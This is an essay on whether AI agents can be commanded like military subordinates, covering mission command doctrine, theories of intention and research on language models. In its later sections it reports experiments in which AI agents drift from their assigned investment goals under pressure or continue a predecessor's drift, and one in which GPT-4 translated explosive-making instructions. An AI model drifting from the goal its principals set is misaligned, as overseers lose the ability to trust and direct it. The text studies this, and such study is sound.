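# Can AI agents be subordinates? Intent, initiative and judgement, and the limits of the comparison with human command

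## Command by intent, and the claim that AI agents can be subordinates

In mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. It developed in the Prussian army in the nineteenth century. NATO has since adopted it as its command philosophy, and the armies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand profess it, though they practise it in rather different ways.

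Militaries developed mission command for human subordinates. Now that language models can carry out long tasks with little supervision, some officers propose commanding AI agents the same way, by giving them the purpose and letting them find the means. Whether this makes sense depends on what human subordinates contribute when command by intent succeeds, and on how much of that an agent can supply.

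### The Prussian origin, and why armies took it up

The German name for mission command, *Auftragstaktik*, means roughly "mission tactics". *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on mission command, traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over Prussia at Jena in 1806 (the manual gives the date as 1809). According to the manual, the reformers realised that a commander in the field often knew more about the battle than the general staff did, but could use that knowledge only if he had the authority to make decisions.

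Stahel (2025), in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, argues that the early reforms gave later thinkers a starting point but that mission command really began in 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and set Albrecht von Roon to reorganise the army. A cabinet order that December warned generals that superiors who step in too early keep their officers from learning independence. Breech-loading rifles then forced infantry out of dense columns, and more came to depend on middle- and lower-ranking officers. In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, young officers often acted without waiting for orders and sometimes made up for their seniors' mistakes. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander, recorded that one staff officer who calmly did as ordered was rebuked and told that the king had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey.

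Many Prussian officers thought this dangerous. The "normal-tacticians", as historians call them, doubted that an army could mass its fire if every subordinate improvised, and they wanted binding, uniform procedures. The field manual of 1888 rejected their view, but the dispute continued into the next century. Practice was even less uniform. A study of three German divisions in the Second World War, which Stahel summarises, found little *Auftragstaktik* at the lower levels, because radio and the habit of leading from the front let senior commanders direct their units closely. Higher up, generals pursued their own plans and presented them as obedience to the order "to destroy the enemy". Both findings apply to machines as well. A good data link removes much of the reason to delegate, and a subordinate with enough latitude to serve the commander's aim can also use it to serve a different one.

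Armies accept that danger because centralised control is worse. The U.S. Army holds that war is chaotic, so no plan foresees everything and no one person has the knowledge or time to make every important decision. The people nearest an event usually see it best. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and can do none of it fully. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, write that the American revival of the idea after 2012 came about because centralised control had failed to keep pace with events in Iraq and Afghanistan.

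Command by intent does not mean delegating as much as possible, and an article from NDU Press (2020), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, criticises that reading of the Prussian example. American doctrine calls for tighter control when many units must coordinate closely, as in an air assault or a river crossing. Soldiers also do not always get the latitude that doctrine gives them. Around the time of the 2019 manual, the Army's chief of staff, General Mark Milley, conceded in a U.S. Army article that "we preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it" from day to day. AI agents should be compared with soldiers as they are actually commanded, rather than with the ideal subordinates in the manual.

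### What the commander states, and what has to be in place already

The central document is the commander's intent, which the U.S. Army defines as a clear and concise statement of the purpose of an operation and the end state the commander wants, written so that subordinates can act on it without further orders when the plan breaks down. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation and links it to the higher commander's aims. The end state describes where friendly forces should be afterwards in relation to the enemy, the ground and the civilian population. Many statements also name key tasks, the few things the force as a whole must do, and Australian doctrine includes the method as well. A statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, since soldiers two levels down have to remember it. Field Marshal Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma, said that he drafted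 only this paragraph himself and left the rest of his operation orders to his staff.

Suppose a company receives an order to seize a bridge intact. The intent is for the brigade to cross the river that night, before the enemy can reinforce the far bank. The company arrives and finds that the defenders have mined the bridge.

The order to "seize the bridge intact" does not cover this situation. If the captain storms the bridge, the defenders may blow it up. Waiting for engineers would probably save the bridge but use up the night. There may also be a ford upstream that would serve the brigade just as well, in which case seizing the bridge was only a means of getting across. The whole case for stating an order's purpose is that it gives the captain a way to choose among these options without having to stop and ask.

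But the paragraph of intent is not enough on its own, and the U.S. Army lists it as one of seven principles. The first is competence. The company must be able to take a defended bridge and recognise a demolition charge, and commanders judge how much to delegate by how well they think a unit can do such things. Shared understanding means that captain and commander see the situation, the purpose and the problem in much the same way. It comes largely from common schooling and doctrine, and it fades unless it is maintained. Mutual trust means that the commander counts on the captain's judgement, and the captain counts on the commander to stand by a sensible decision that turns out badly.

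Mission orders state the results to be achieved and leave out the methods. They also leave out whatever the force already takes for granted, so a good order can be brief only because of years of training. Doctrine also requires disciplined initiative, which means following the plan until it no longer fits and then acting for the commander's purpose without waiting to be told. The Army's favourite example is Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered about 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy they found, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. Risk acceptance means that commanders and subordinates weigh a danger, reduce it where they can, and then go ahead without certainty. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, which is risking the force without reasonable information about the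 outcome.

### The claim that agents are subordinates

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and a control loop so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. Since April 2026, Army Cyber Command has been building what its commander calls an "agent workforce", including agents for every role in a cyber protection team. MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet on government technology, reported in October that a human still checks all of the agents' work. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, gives commanders agents that analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, while people still choose the targets.

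Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay for the defence site War on the Rocks, argues for something bolder than these supervised assistants. Nichols, who rose from enlisted airman to officer and has led cyber missions, objects to talk of "using" AI because it treats agents as tools rather than as forces to be commanded. The essay argues that the Pentagon should organise agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions and give them intent. A commander would first learn what a given agent can do, then translate intent to suit it, and come to trust it by watching how it performs when out of contact. Because agents that depend on a vendor's distant servers fail when the link does, Nichols argues that units should run models on hardware they control.

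The essay gives two arguments that agents really are subordinates. One relies on a national security memorandum of June 2026, which called for autonomous systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols reasons that respect implies a choice between following a rule and breaking it, and that no tool has that choice. This argument depends heavily on one word, and "respect" here may mean only that a system conforms to somebody's authority, as a lock does when it opens only for the right key.

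Nichols also argues from experience. Since 2023 Nichols has run dozens of agents at home, on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers, with the mission of buying underpriced AI hardware before resellers can. Nichols reports failing to convey intent to them at first, then learning how. This testimony carries some weight because Nichols has also commanded airmen, but it is one hobbyist's account, without figures, of a task in which a bad decision would lose a little money. The essay grounds its trust in the agents on Nichols understanding the model's behaviour well enough to limit the damage with guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on its tools. A commander has no kill switch for a lieutenant, so to that extent the relationship looks like control with some delegation inside it.

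Nichols concedes outright that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable by being made a subordinate. The essay's remedy is for human commanders to own all the risk.

### How the seven principles fare with machines

Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) made a more systematic comparison before the essay did, considering whether each of the Army's principles could apply to an armed robot. Bunker started from the view that mission command had been made for people alone, and that machines, in a phrase AUSA (the Association of the United States Army) quotes, do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adopts Bunker's ratings of the principles in its own proposal, under which a human sets the mission and its limits and a machine decides how to carry it out.

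| Principle | Rating for machines | What Hepworth and colleagues add |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but the machine does not return it |
| Shared understanding | Yes and No | Researchers disagree on whether it extends from technical matters to moral ones |
| Commander's intent | Yes and No | Intent can set bounds on a machine's actions, but battlefield uncertainty blurs them |
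| Mission orders | Yes and No | Simple tasks carry over easily; broad missions contain implied actions that need context |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and No | The more complex the setting, the likelier a misreading or a step out of bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can quantify risk and settle on a course of action |
| Competence | Yes | In their example, training, testing and certification come before the mission |

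The one flat "No" does not trouble Hepworth and colleagues much, because they think one-way confidence is enough for people and machines to work together. They illustrate this with a story in which a robot vehicle evacuates a casualty, but because the story is invented, it cannot show that a machine would behave so well.

Four of the seven ratings are "Yes and No", and some of those four have held up better than others since 2020. Part of the difficulty then was turning a commander's words into something a machine could process, but language models now accept orders in ordinary English. Supplying the context for those orders is harder. Jensen and Kwon argue that a soldier could state intent to a swarm of drones if the algorithm shared the soldier's points of reference, and they want the Army to compile these references as data. The captain at the bridge learned them at school and on exercises,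 and would have trouble writing them all down.

The two plain "Yes" ratings, for competence and risk, look too generous. Nichols cites test results in which one recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a thirty-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders infer from what a soldier can do what else the soldier can probably do, and that inference is unsafe for an agent with a record like this. An agent may well estimate the odds that the bridge will explode better than the captain can, but the captain who then leads the company across also risks life and career on the estimate. Bunker's "Yes" fits calculating a risk, but it is much less clear that it fits accepting one.

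### The argument from analogy

Neither Nichols nor Bunker lists everything that a human subordinate does under mission command. Drawn from doctrine and from the dispute so far, the list has eight entries. A subordinate

1. understands the commander's intent;
2. adopts it, so that it guides what the subordinate does;
3. fills in what the commander left unsaid;
4. knows when to depart from orders;
5. judges well in cases that no rule settles;
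6. obeys lawful authority, and only that;
7. can be trusted;
8. answers for the result.

The argument's remaining premise is that an agent is like a subordinate to the extent that it meets the same conditions, so the conclusion is a matter of degree. An agent might meet the first condition fully, the fourth in some settings and the last not at all, and a commander could reasonably rely on it for some missions but not others. Commanders already treat people this way, delegating according to each unit's training and record.

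Critics can deny that agents meet one of the conditions, which is a matter for evidence. They can also deny that the conditions are so easily separated. A company that understood perfectly why the brigade needed to cross, but did not care, would be worse than useless at the bridge, because its understanding would help it produce convincing excuses. If adopting a purpose is what makes understanding it valuable, then crediting agents for understanding alone means little.

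Defenders reply that people can make up for what the agent lacks. The U.S. Army already holds that commanders may delegate authority but never responsibility, so a commander who owns the risk of an agent's actions is doing something familiar. But under the same doctrine, a human subordinate remains accountable to the commander for how he or she used the authority, and this second layer of accountability is missing with an agent.

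"Does the same" is also ambiguous. An agent in charge of a few ground robots, sent to the mined bridge, might report the mines, propose the ford and give the brigade's crossing as its reason, just as a good captain would. That could be enough for a commander who cares only about tonight's crossing. But a commander who wants to send the agent somewhere else tomorrow, out of radio contact, needs to know whether it proposed the ford because the brigade had to cross or because similar reports had scored well in training.

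## What it is to have an intention

The agent at the mined bridge proposed the ford, and whether it did so to get the brigade across is a question about intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. The captain may intend to cross tonight, may send scouts upstream with the intention of finding a ford, and may cross or send the scouts intentionally. Commander's intent is a message, so it is not an intention in any of these senses.

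### Desire, prediction and aim

A person can want to do something without intending to do it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper, but knows there is not enough time for both. There is nothing wrong with wanting to do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both while knowing this.

Predicting is also different from intending, since the captain may expect casualties without intending any. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped the modern debate, illustrated the difference with a shopper who carries a list and a detective who follows, writing down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may be identical, but an intention works like the shopper's. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the list and the basket disagree, the shopper changes the basket,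 while the detective corrects the list.

Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, one that asks for the agent's reason. If we ask why the scouts went upstream, the answer is that they wanted to find a ford, and if we ask why they wanted a ford, the answer is to get the brigade across. These answers run from means to end, the reverse of the order in which the captain worked out what to do. The question doesn't apply if the agent didn't know they were doing the thing, but it still applies if they did it for no particular reason. Anscombe also thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without having to watch themselves and infer it.

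A language model will nearly always give an answer when asked why it did something. But it can read its own transcript, so it may be inferring the reason from the record of what it did, as a detective would.

Many things pursue goals without having intentions in this sense. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course towards an aircraft without having weighed up whether to go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action describes the fuller human case, in which a person has usually adopted the goal after assessing the options and is aware of both the activity and its aim. Awareness is hard to test for in a machine, but Bratman's account requires less, and most of what it requires can be observed in behaviour.

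### What a plan does

Bratman holds that people form intentions because they are planning creatures. Suppose the captain decides to use the ford. The captain then does not reopen the question every few minutes, and someone has to work out how to get the vehicles down the bank. The decision also rules out options that would defeat it, such as sending the only recovery vehicle back to the bridge. Settling the matter is useful because nobody can deliberate well under fire, and because other people can build on a settled decision. The brigade, for example, can start moving trucks towards the ford only if the captain will still want them there in an hour.

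Bratman tests the demand for consistency with the example of someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each. The player knows that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. The targets are hard to hit, so trying for both is sensible. If the player hits one, that hit is intentional. Yet the player cannot rationally have intended to hit each target, knowing that hitting both was impossible. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended that exact thing. A captain who sends one platoon to the bridge and another to the ford, knowing that the brigade can use only one route, is in much the same position. The captain intends to try both routes and get the brigade across.

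Critics have asked why anyone should stick to a plan when the time comes to act. If the general benefits of planning count as reasons for each planned act, then a foolish decision creates a reason to carry it out. If they do not, Bratman seems to recommend a habit that will sometimes be irrational to follow. Part of his later answer is that reason forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending the means. A person can therefore also comply by giving up the end. This suits a subordinate, since the right response to a mined bridge is sometimes to stop trying to take it.

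An AI agent that can redo its deliberation in seconds has less need than a tired captain to avoid reconsidering. But the brigade's trucks still depend on the decision not changing, however quickly the agent could revise it.

### Commitments that can lapse

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into a logic for artificial agents. An online survey page, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven properties that they wanted intentions to have. Among them, agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed and tend to try again, and they need not intend every side effect they expect. The core of the theory is the *persistent goal*, for which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the full formula. In words, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* (say, that the company holds the bridge intact) when:

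1. it believes that *p* is not yet true;
2. it has chosen *p*, meaning that *p* comes true later in every future compatible with its choices;
3. it will not give up this choice before it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

An agent then intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing it was about to do it. The belief condition rules out cases where the agent gets what it wants by luck. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him becomes so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man got what he wanted, but he never believed that he was about to kill his uncle with the car.

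Cohen and Levesque's paper opens with a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but then does something else. After the manufacturer makes it more committed, Willie delivers a beer that the owner has just cancelled. It is repaired again, and the owner asks for the last bottle in the house. Willie fetches the bottle, smashes it and leaves, because smashing it makes the goal impossible and so ends the commitment. The second condition rules this out, because an agent that chooses only futures in which the owner gets the beer cannot also choose to smash the bottle.

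To handle the cancelled beer, Cohen and Levesque define a version of the persistent goal that is relative to a reason *q*. The agent may then also drop *p* if it comes to believe that *q* no longer holds. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe commitment without this option as fanatical.

In the bridge example, *p* is that the company holds the bridge, and *q* is that the brigade needs it to cross tonight. A fanatical company would keep attacking even after the brigade had crossed by the ford, because the enemy would still hold the bridge and taking it would still be possible. If the goal is relative to *q*, the company can drop it on learning that the brigade has crossed. One reason can also depend on another. The brigade's crossing serves some purpose of the division's, and if the enemy abandons the far bank altogether, the brigade may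 not need to cross at all.

But the definition permits the company to stop without requiring it to. An agent that believes *p* is already true, or impossible, has to drop the goal, because in this logic it cannot choose a future that it believes will not happen. When *q* lapses, however, the agent may carry on. Command by intent needs the stronger rule that a subordinate *should* drop a task that no longer serves the purpose. It also needs some standard for how well founded the subordinate's belief must be. A company that wrongly concluded from a rumour that the brigade had crossed elsewhere could abandon its task and still satisfy the definition.

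Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, found in 1992 that the theory had stranger consequences. Under it, an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because after the first time it would already believe it had just done it. Creel and colleagues fix this by tying every intended action to an outcome. A lumberjack's second stroke carries out a new intention because it is meant to deepen the cut. Under this revision, even a single axe stroke has a task and a purpose, as a mission order does.

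### Intended effects and side effects

Most actions have several foreseeable effects, and a commander may need to know which of them the subordinate was trying to bring about. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a test. An agent acted in order to bring about an effect if, had that effect been guaranteed whatever the agent did, some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it chose.

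Suppose an agent can shell a guard post beside the bridge. It values clearing the post at 10, destroying the farmhouse next door at −2, and using the ammunition at −1. Shelling would do all three, for a total of 7, and holding fire scores 0, so the agent shells.

| Effect assumed to happen anyway | Score for shelling | Score for holding fire | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | The agent shells |
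| Guard post cleared | 7 | 10 | Intended |
| Farmhouse destroyed | 7 | −2 | Side effect |

The test needs an addition when someone has two aims. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead and values each death equally. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so neither death would count as intended if the test were applied to one effect at a time. Their definition therefore uses the smallest set of effects that would remove his reason for acting if they were all going to happen anyway.

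The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst uses to model the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for the man dying, the person at the lever intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is relative to a model. People share at least some sense of which distinctions a human defendant would draw, but nobody has a comparable sense for an AI agent, and an analyst who wanted to excuse one could probably find a set of variables that did so.

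Nor does calling the farmhouse a side effect mean that the agent destroyed it by accident. Anscombe described a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. Most people would say that he poisons the household intentionally, though all he intends is to do his job. (The law often treats near-certain side effects as a form of intent too.)

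*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work and corrects part of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had also defined an intended outcome as the best of the possible results, which could credit an agent with intending things beyond its control. For example, a recommendation algorithm rewarded for viewing time might do best if the viewer fell asleep with the app running. It could then count as intending that outcome, even though it could do nothing to bring it about. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends only outcomes that it believes it can affect.

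They also give a version for observers who do not know the agent's utilities or beliefs. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. This gives the same results as the version based on the agent's beliefs if the agent always adapts optimally and changes course only when it gains by doing so. In the video game CoinRun, one agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its aim.

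Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user wrote in the same message that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get the user help. When instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 kept hinting after the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana". These demonstrations used single conversations, and Ward and colleagues reported no success rates.

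The commander can easily apply the same test at the bridge by telling the agent that the brigade has already crossed elsewhere. If the agent still recommends the ford, getting the brigade across was not its reason.

One of the GPT-4 trials shows how this can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have helped the model recognise what the text was, or changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. Adding a sentence to a prompt changes more than the one outcome it is meant to settle, so a commander would want to run the bridge test several times in different words.

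### Whether the intention belongs to the software

All of these tests rely on behaviour, but John Searle argued that behaviour cannot settle whether something has an intention. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle's argument has three premises: a program manipulates symbols by their form alone; thoughts, including intentions, are about things; and a symbol's form alone cannot make it about anything. He concluded that running a program is not enough to have an intention. On this view, an agent's plan is about the ford only in the way a map is, because people read it that way, and the agent's intentions likewise derive from people.

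The weakest of these is the third premise. The person in the room is one part of a larger system, just as a neuron is one part of a brain, and no single neuron understands Chinese either. Searle replied that the person could memorise the whole rulebook and still understand nothing. A system connected to the world is harder to dismiss. If the agent's cameras find the ford, its robots get stuck because it misjudged the depth, and it then changes the plan, its symbols are connected to the river by more than a reader's interpretation. Searle answered that cameras only deliver more symbols. But the optic nerve delivers only patterns of firing, and Searle never explained in any detail what further power brains have. He accepted that a program might behave just as a person would. If so, a commander concerned only with tonight's crossing could accept his whole argument without doing anything differently,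 though the argument may still matter for deciding who is to blame.

Daniel Dennett began instead with how people predict one another. They treat something as having beliefs and desires when they work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and then expect it to act accordingly. For some systems this works reliably, and better than any other practical method. Dennett's most disputed premise is that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being such a system. If so, an agent that people can best predict by supposing that it wants the brigade across does want that. Dennett thought that human purposes were borrowed too, from natural selection.

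The philosopher Ned Block objected by imagining a machine that looks up a stored, sensible reply to every possible conversation. Its users could predict it as they would a person, but it does no thinking. Dennett's defenders can point out that the table of replies would not fit in the universe, and that any machine doing the same job in a reasonable space must have some real organisation inside. That is a good answer, though in giving it they concede that what is inside the machine matters to some extent. Dennett's view also has a plainer gap when applied to intention, because one successful prediction does not distinguish a commitment from a passing desire. For a commitment, we would have to be able to keep predicting what the agent does from the same goal, through distractions and changes of circumstance.

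Ward and colleagues mention Murray Shanahan's warning against loose talk of what language models "believe" or "intend". Shanahan and two co-authors later proposed that such models play roles. A model trained on human writing learns to continue a text as some writer might. If the text opens with a helpful assistant speaking, the model produces what that character would say next. On this view, the intentions belong to the character and not to the model, just as an actor playing Macbeth is not planning a murder. Shanahan's illustration is a guessing game in which the model claims to have thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the last step is rerun, the model may name a different object that fits its answers equally well, whereas a person who had really picked an object would name the same one every time.

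But an agent with tools, unlike an actor on stage, actually sends the message or moves the robot. Shanahan and his co-authors accepted that such role play could do real harm. Developers now also train agents on whether they complete their tasks, so learning to imitate writers is only part of how these systems are made. If one character's goal governed every step of a week's work, it would be hard to say what the system lacked by only playing a part. The role-play view is still useful for predicting that changing the text may change the goal, if the goal belongs to a character in that text.

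### Plans inside the model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a case in which a model settled on a word in advance, although the guessing game suggests that a model may settle nothing in advance. They traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". *ParaScopes* (2025) counts this kind of circuit analysis among the strongest evidence that language models plan.

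A model may represent a later word in its activations without using it, so finding the word there does not show that the model is planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can read from sites that affect the output when experimenters alter them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that an internal feature both represent the later word and influence the words that lead up to it. This is close to Bratman's requirement that an intention shape the choice of means.

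How far ahead language models plan seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found this across artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The models drew mostly on recent computation. They also kept information about correct continuations that they did not go on to use, which may mean that they had not yet chosen a continuation, or only that they kept information about the alternatives after choosing.

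Planning to the end of a line of verse means planning only a few words ahead. An agent working for hours keeps most of its plan in written notes and in the record of what it has done, so we have to judge from its conduct whether it remains committed to that plan.

### Whether goals last

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the first long test of whether AI agents keep to their assigned goal. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The two goals called for different shares. The agent then received news reports and emails from clients and staff that put it under pressure to pursue the other goal, but none contained an order to switch. The drift score compares an agent's investments with those it made in a run without pressure.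 If it put 80 per cent of the budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. Each condition had 20 runs.

Agents drifted when their instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other consideration completely. Emails that appealed to helpfulness, for instance towards pension funds, caused more drift than blunt demands.

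This score may partly measure something other than weak commitment. A human fund manager who received a stream of complaints from clients might reasonably conclude that the owners wanted something more than profit. On Bratman's account, intentions resist reconsideration but can change in response to new information, and the score does not distinguish such changes from weak commitment. The explicit instructions removed the doubt about what the owners wanted, which may be part of why they worked so well.

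Arike and colleagues ran a better test of commitment by asking the agents to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 such steps, though it showed slight drift by failing to sell some old ones. Across all the models, failing to sell old shares was more common than buying the wrong ones.

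When asked at the end what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, so the agents' answers to Anscombe's question matched their conduct. But an agent that had only read its recent trades would give the same answers, so the match does not show that the agents knew their purpose the way the shopper does.

To find out what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift went away. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the drift came back. The agents appeared to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

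In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, running each condition ten times. Under pressure alone, they showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the version that reasons before answering, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned the fund to the right goal. After GPT-4o mini had drifted for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the old holdings.

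This is roughly what the role-play view predicts, since the instructions stayed the same and only the surrounding record changed. But people also pick up bad habits from their predecessors, and neither experiment included human fund managers for comparison. The models are also now at least a year old. In a second setting, an emergency room, Menon and colleagues found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the environment.

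Their final variation makes the earlier good results harder to interpret. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, the researchers rewrote the agent's original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the standard version and Qwen3-235B consistently kept seeking profit. The researchers didn't announce the change, so the test was harsh. Still, an agent that merely repeats what it did before will look steadfast as long as its orders stay the same, and will keep going when it ought to stop. A commander testing the bridge agent would therefore have to change the purpose halfway through the exercise, and on another run start the agent with the log of a unit that had drifted from its purpose.

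## Understanding what a commander means

An agent can pursue a goal for days and still be useless if it has misunderstood what the commander wanted. Subordinates have to work out the purpose behind a few words, often without being able to ask. Philosophers and psychologists were studying how listeners do this long before people started giving orders to software.

### Speaker's meaning and common ground

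The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that meaning something by a remark involves two intentions. The speaker intends the remark to produce a response in the hearer, and intends the hearer to respond at least partly because they recognise that first intention. Grice contrasted this with leaving someone's handkerchief at a murder scene so that detectives will suspect its owner, which fails if the detectives see why it was left. An order relies on the recipient recognising the intention behind it. The captain seizes the bridge because they can see that the brigade commander wants it done.

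To recognise a speaker's intention, a hearer often has to infer much that the speaker hasn't said. In an example from Grice's later lectures, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if it were shut, so the driver assumes that it is open. Grice thought hearers could reason like this because they expect speakers to cooperate: to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, to believe what they say, to stay relevant and to be clear. An officer ordered to "seize the bridge intact" can likewise infer that a damaged bridge would be a problem, because the commander would otherwise have had little reason to add "intact".

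Understanding an order depends on common ground, which is what speaker and hearer both take for granted and know that they both take for granted. The psychologist Herbert Clark traced it to three sources: belonging to the same community, sharing the same surroundings, and having taken part in the same conversation. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan and his cavalry commander, Lord Lucan, served in the same army but saw different parts of the battlefield. Raglan, on the heights, could see Russian troops removing captured British guns, and he ordered the cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns". Lucan, in the valley below, could not see them. The obvious guns from where he stood were a Russian battery at the far end of the valley, and the Light Brigade charged it.

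Training on manuals, histories and memoirs gives language models much of the first kind of common ground. They have access to the surroundings only through maps, reports and cameras, and to the earlier conversation only if someone has saved it where they can read it.

What each side knows about the other's knowledge also matters. If the captain finds mines under the bridge and suspects that the commander didn't know about them when choosing the word "intact", the word is still good evidence of what the commander wanted, but weaker evidence that the commander would want an assault now.

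### Working back from the order to the goal

A hearer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to revise a guess about the speaker's purpose. Suppose the radio fails just after the captain hears "seize the bridge intact", so the paragraph of intent never arrives. The captain can think of two reasons for the order. The brigade may want to cross the bridge or deny it to the enemy. From what the captain knows of the campaign, the first has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3.

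A commander who wanted to cross would probably say "intact", though some would think it too obvious to mention, so call the chance 0.8. One who wanted only to stop the enemy would have less reason to say it, perhaps 0.2. The probability that the brigade wants to cross, given the word, is then

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

Leaving the word out would also have been informative, because the probability of a crossing would then have fallen to about 0.37 (0.14 ÷ 0.38).

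The difference between the two purposes matters once the company finds the mines. If the brigade only wants to deny the bridge to the enemy, the captain can provoke the defenders into blowing it up and then withdraw. If the brigade wants to cross, losing the bridge would be a disaster.

The probabilities in this calculation depend on common ground. If this brigade's staff habitually put "intact" into every order about a bridge, the word is equally likely under both purposes, and the probability stays at 0.7. An agent that had learned how orders read in general, but not how this staff writes them, would be too confident. The calculation also covers only the purposes that the hearer has thought of. If the bridge carries the water main for a nearby town and the commander wants to keep the water running, the calculation will omit that purpose unless the captain thinks of it.

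People seem to infer goals in roughly this way. In 2009 the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people simple animations of a figure moving around obstacles and asked which of several places it was heading for. A Bayesian model that assumed the figure was taking sensible routes to its goal predicted their answers closely. But unlike a captain on a bad radio link, the viewers could see the whole scene, including the obstacles.

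### How often officers get it right

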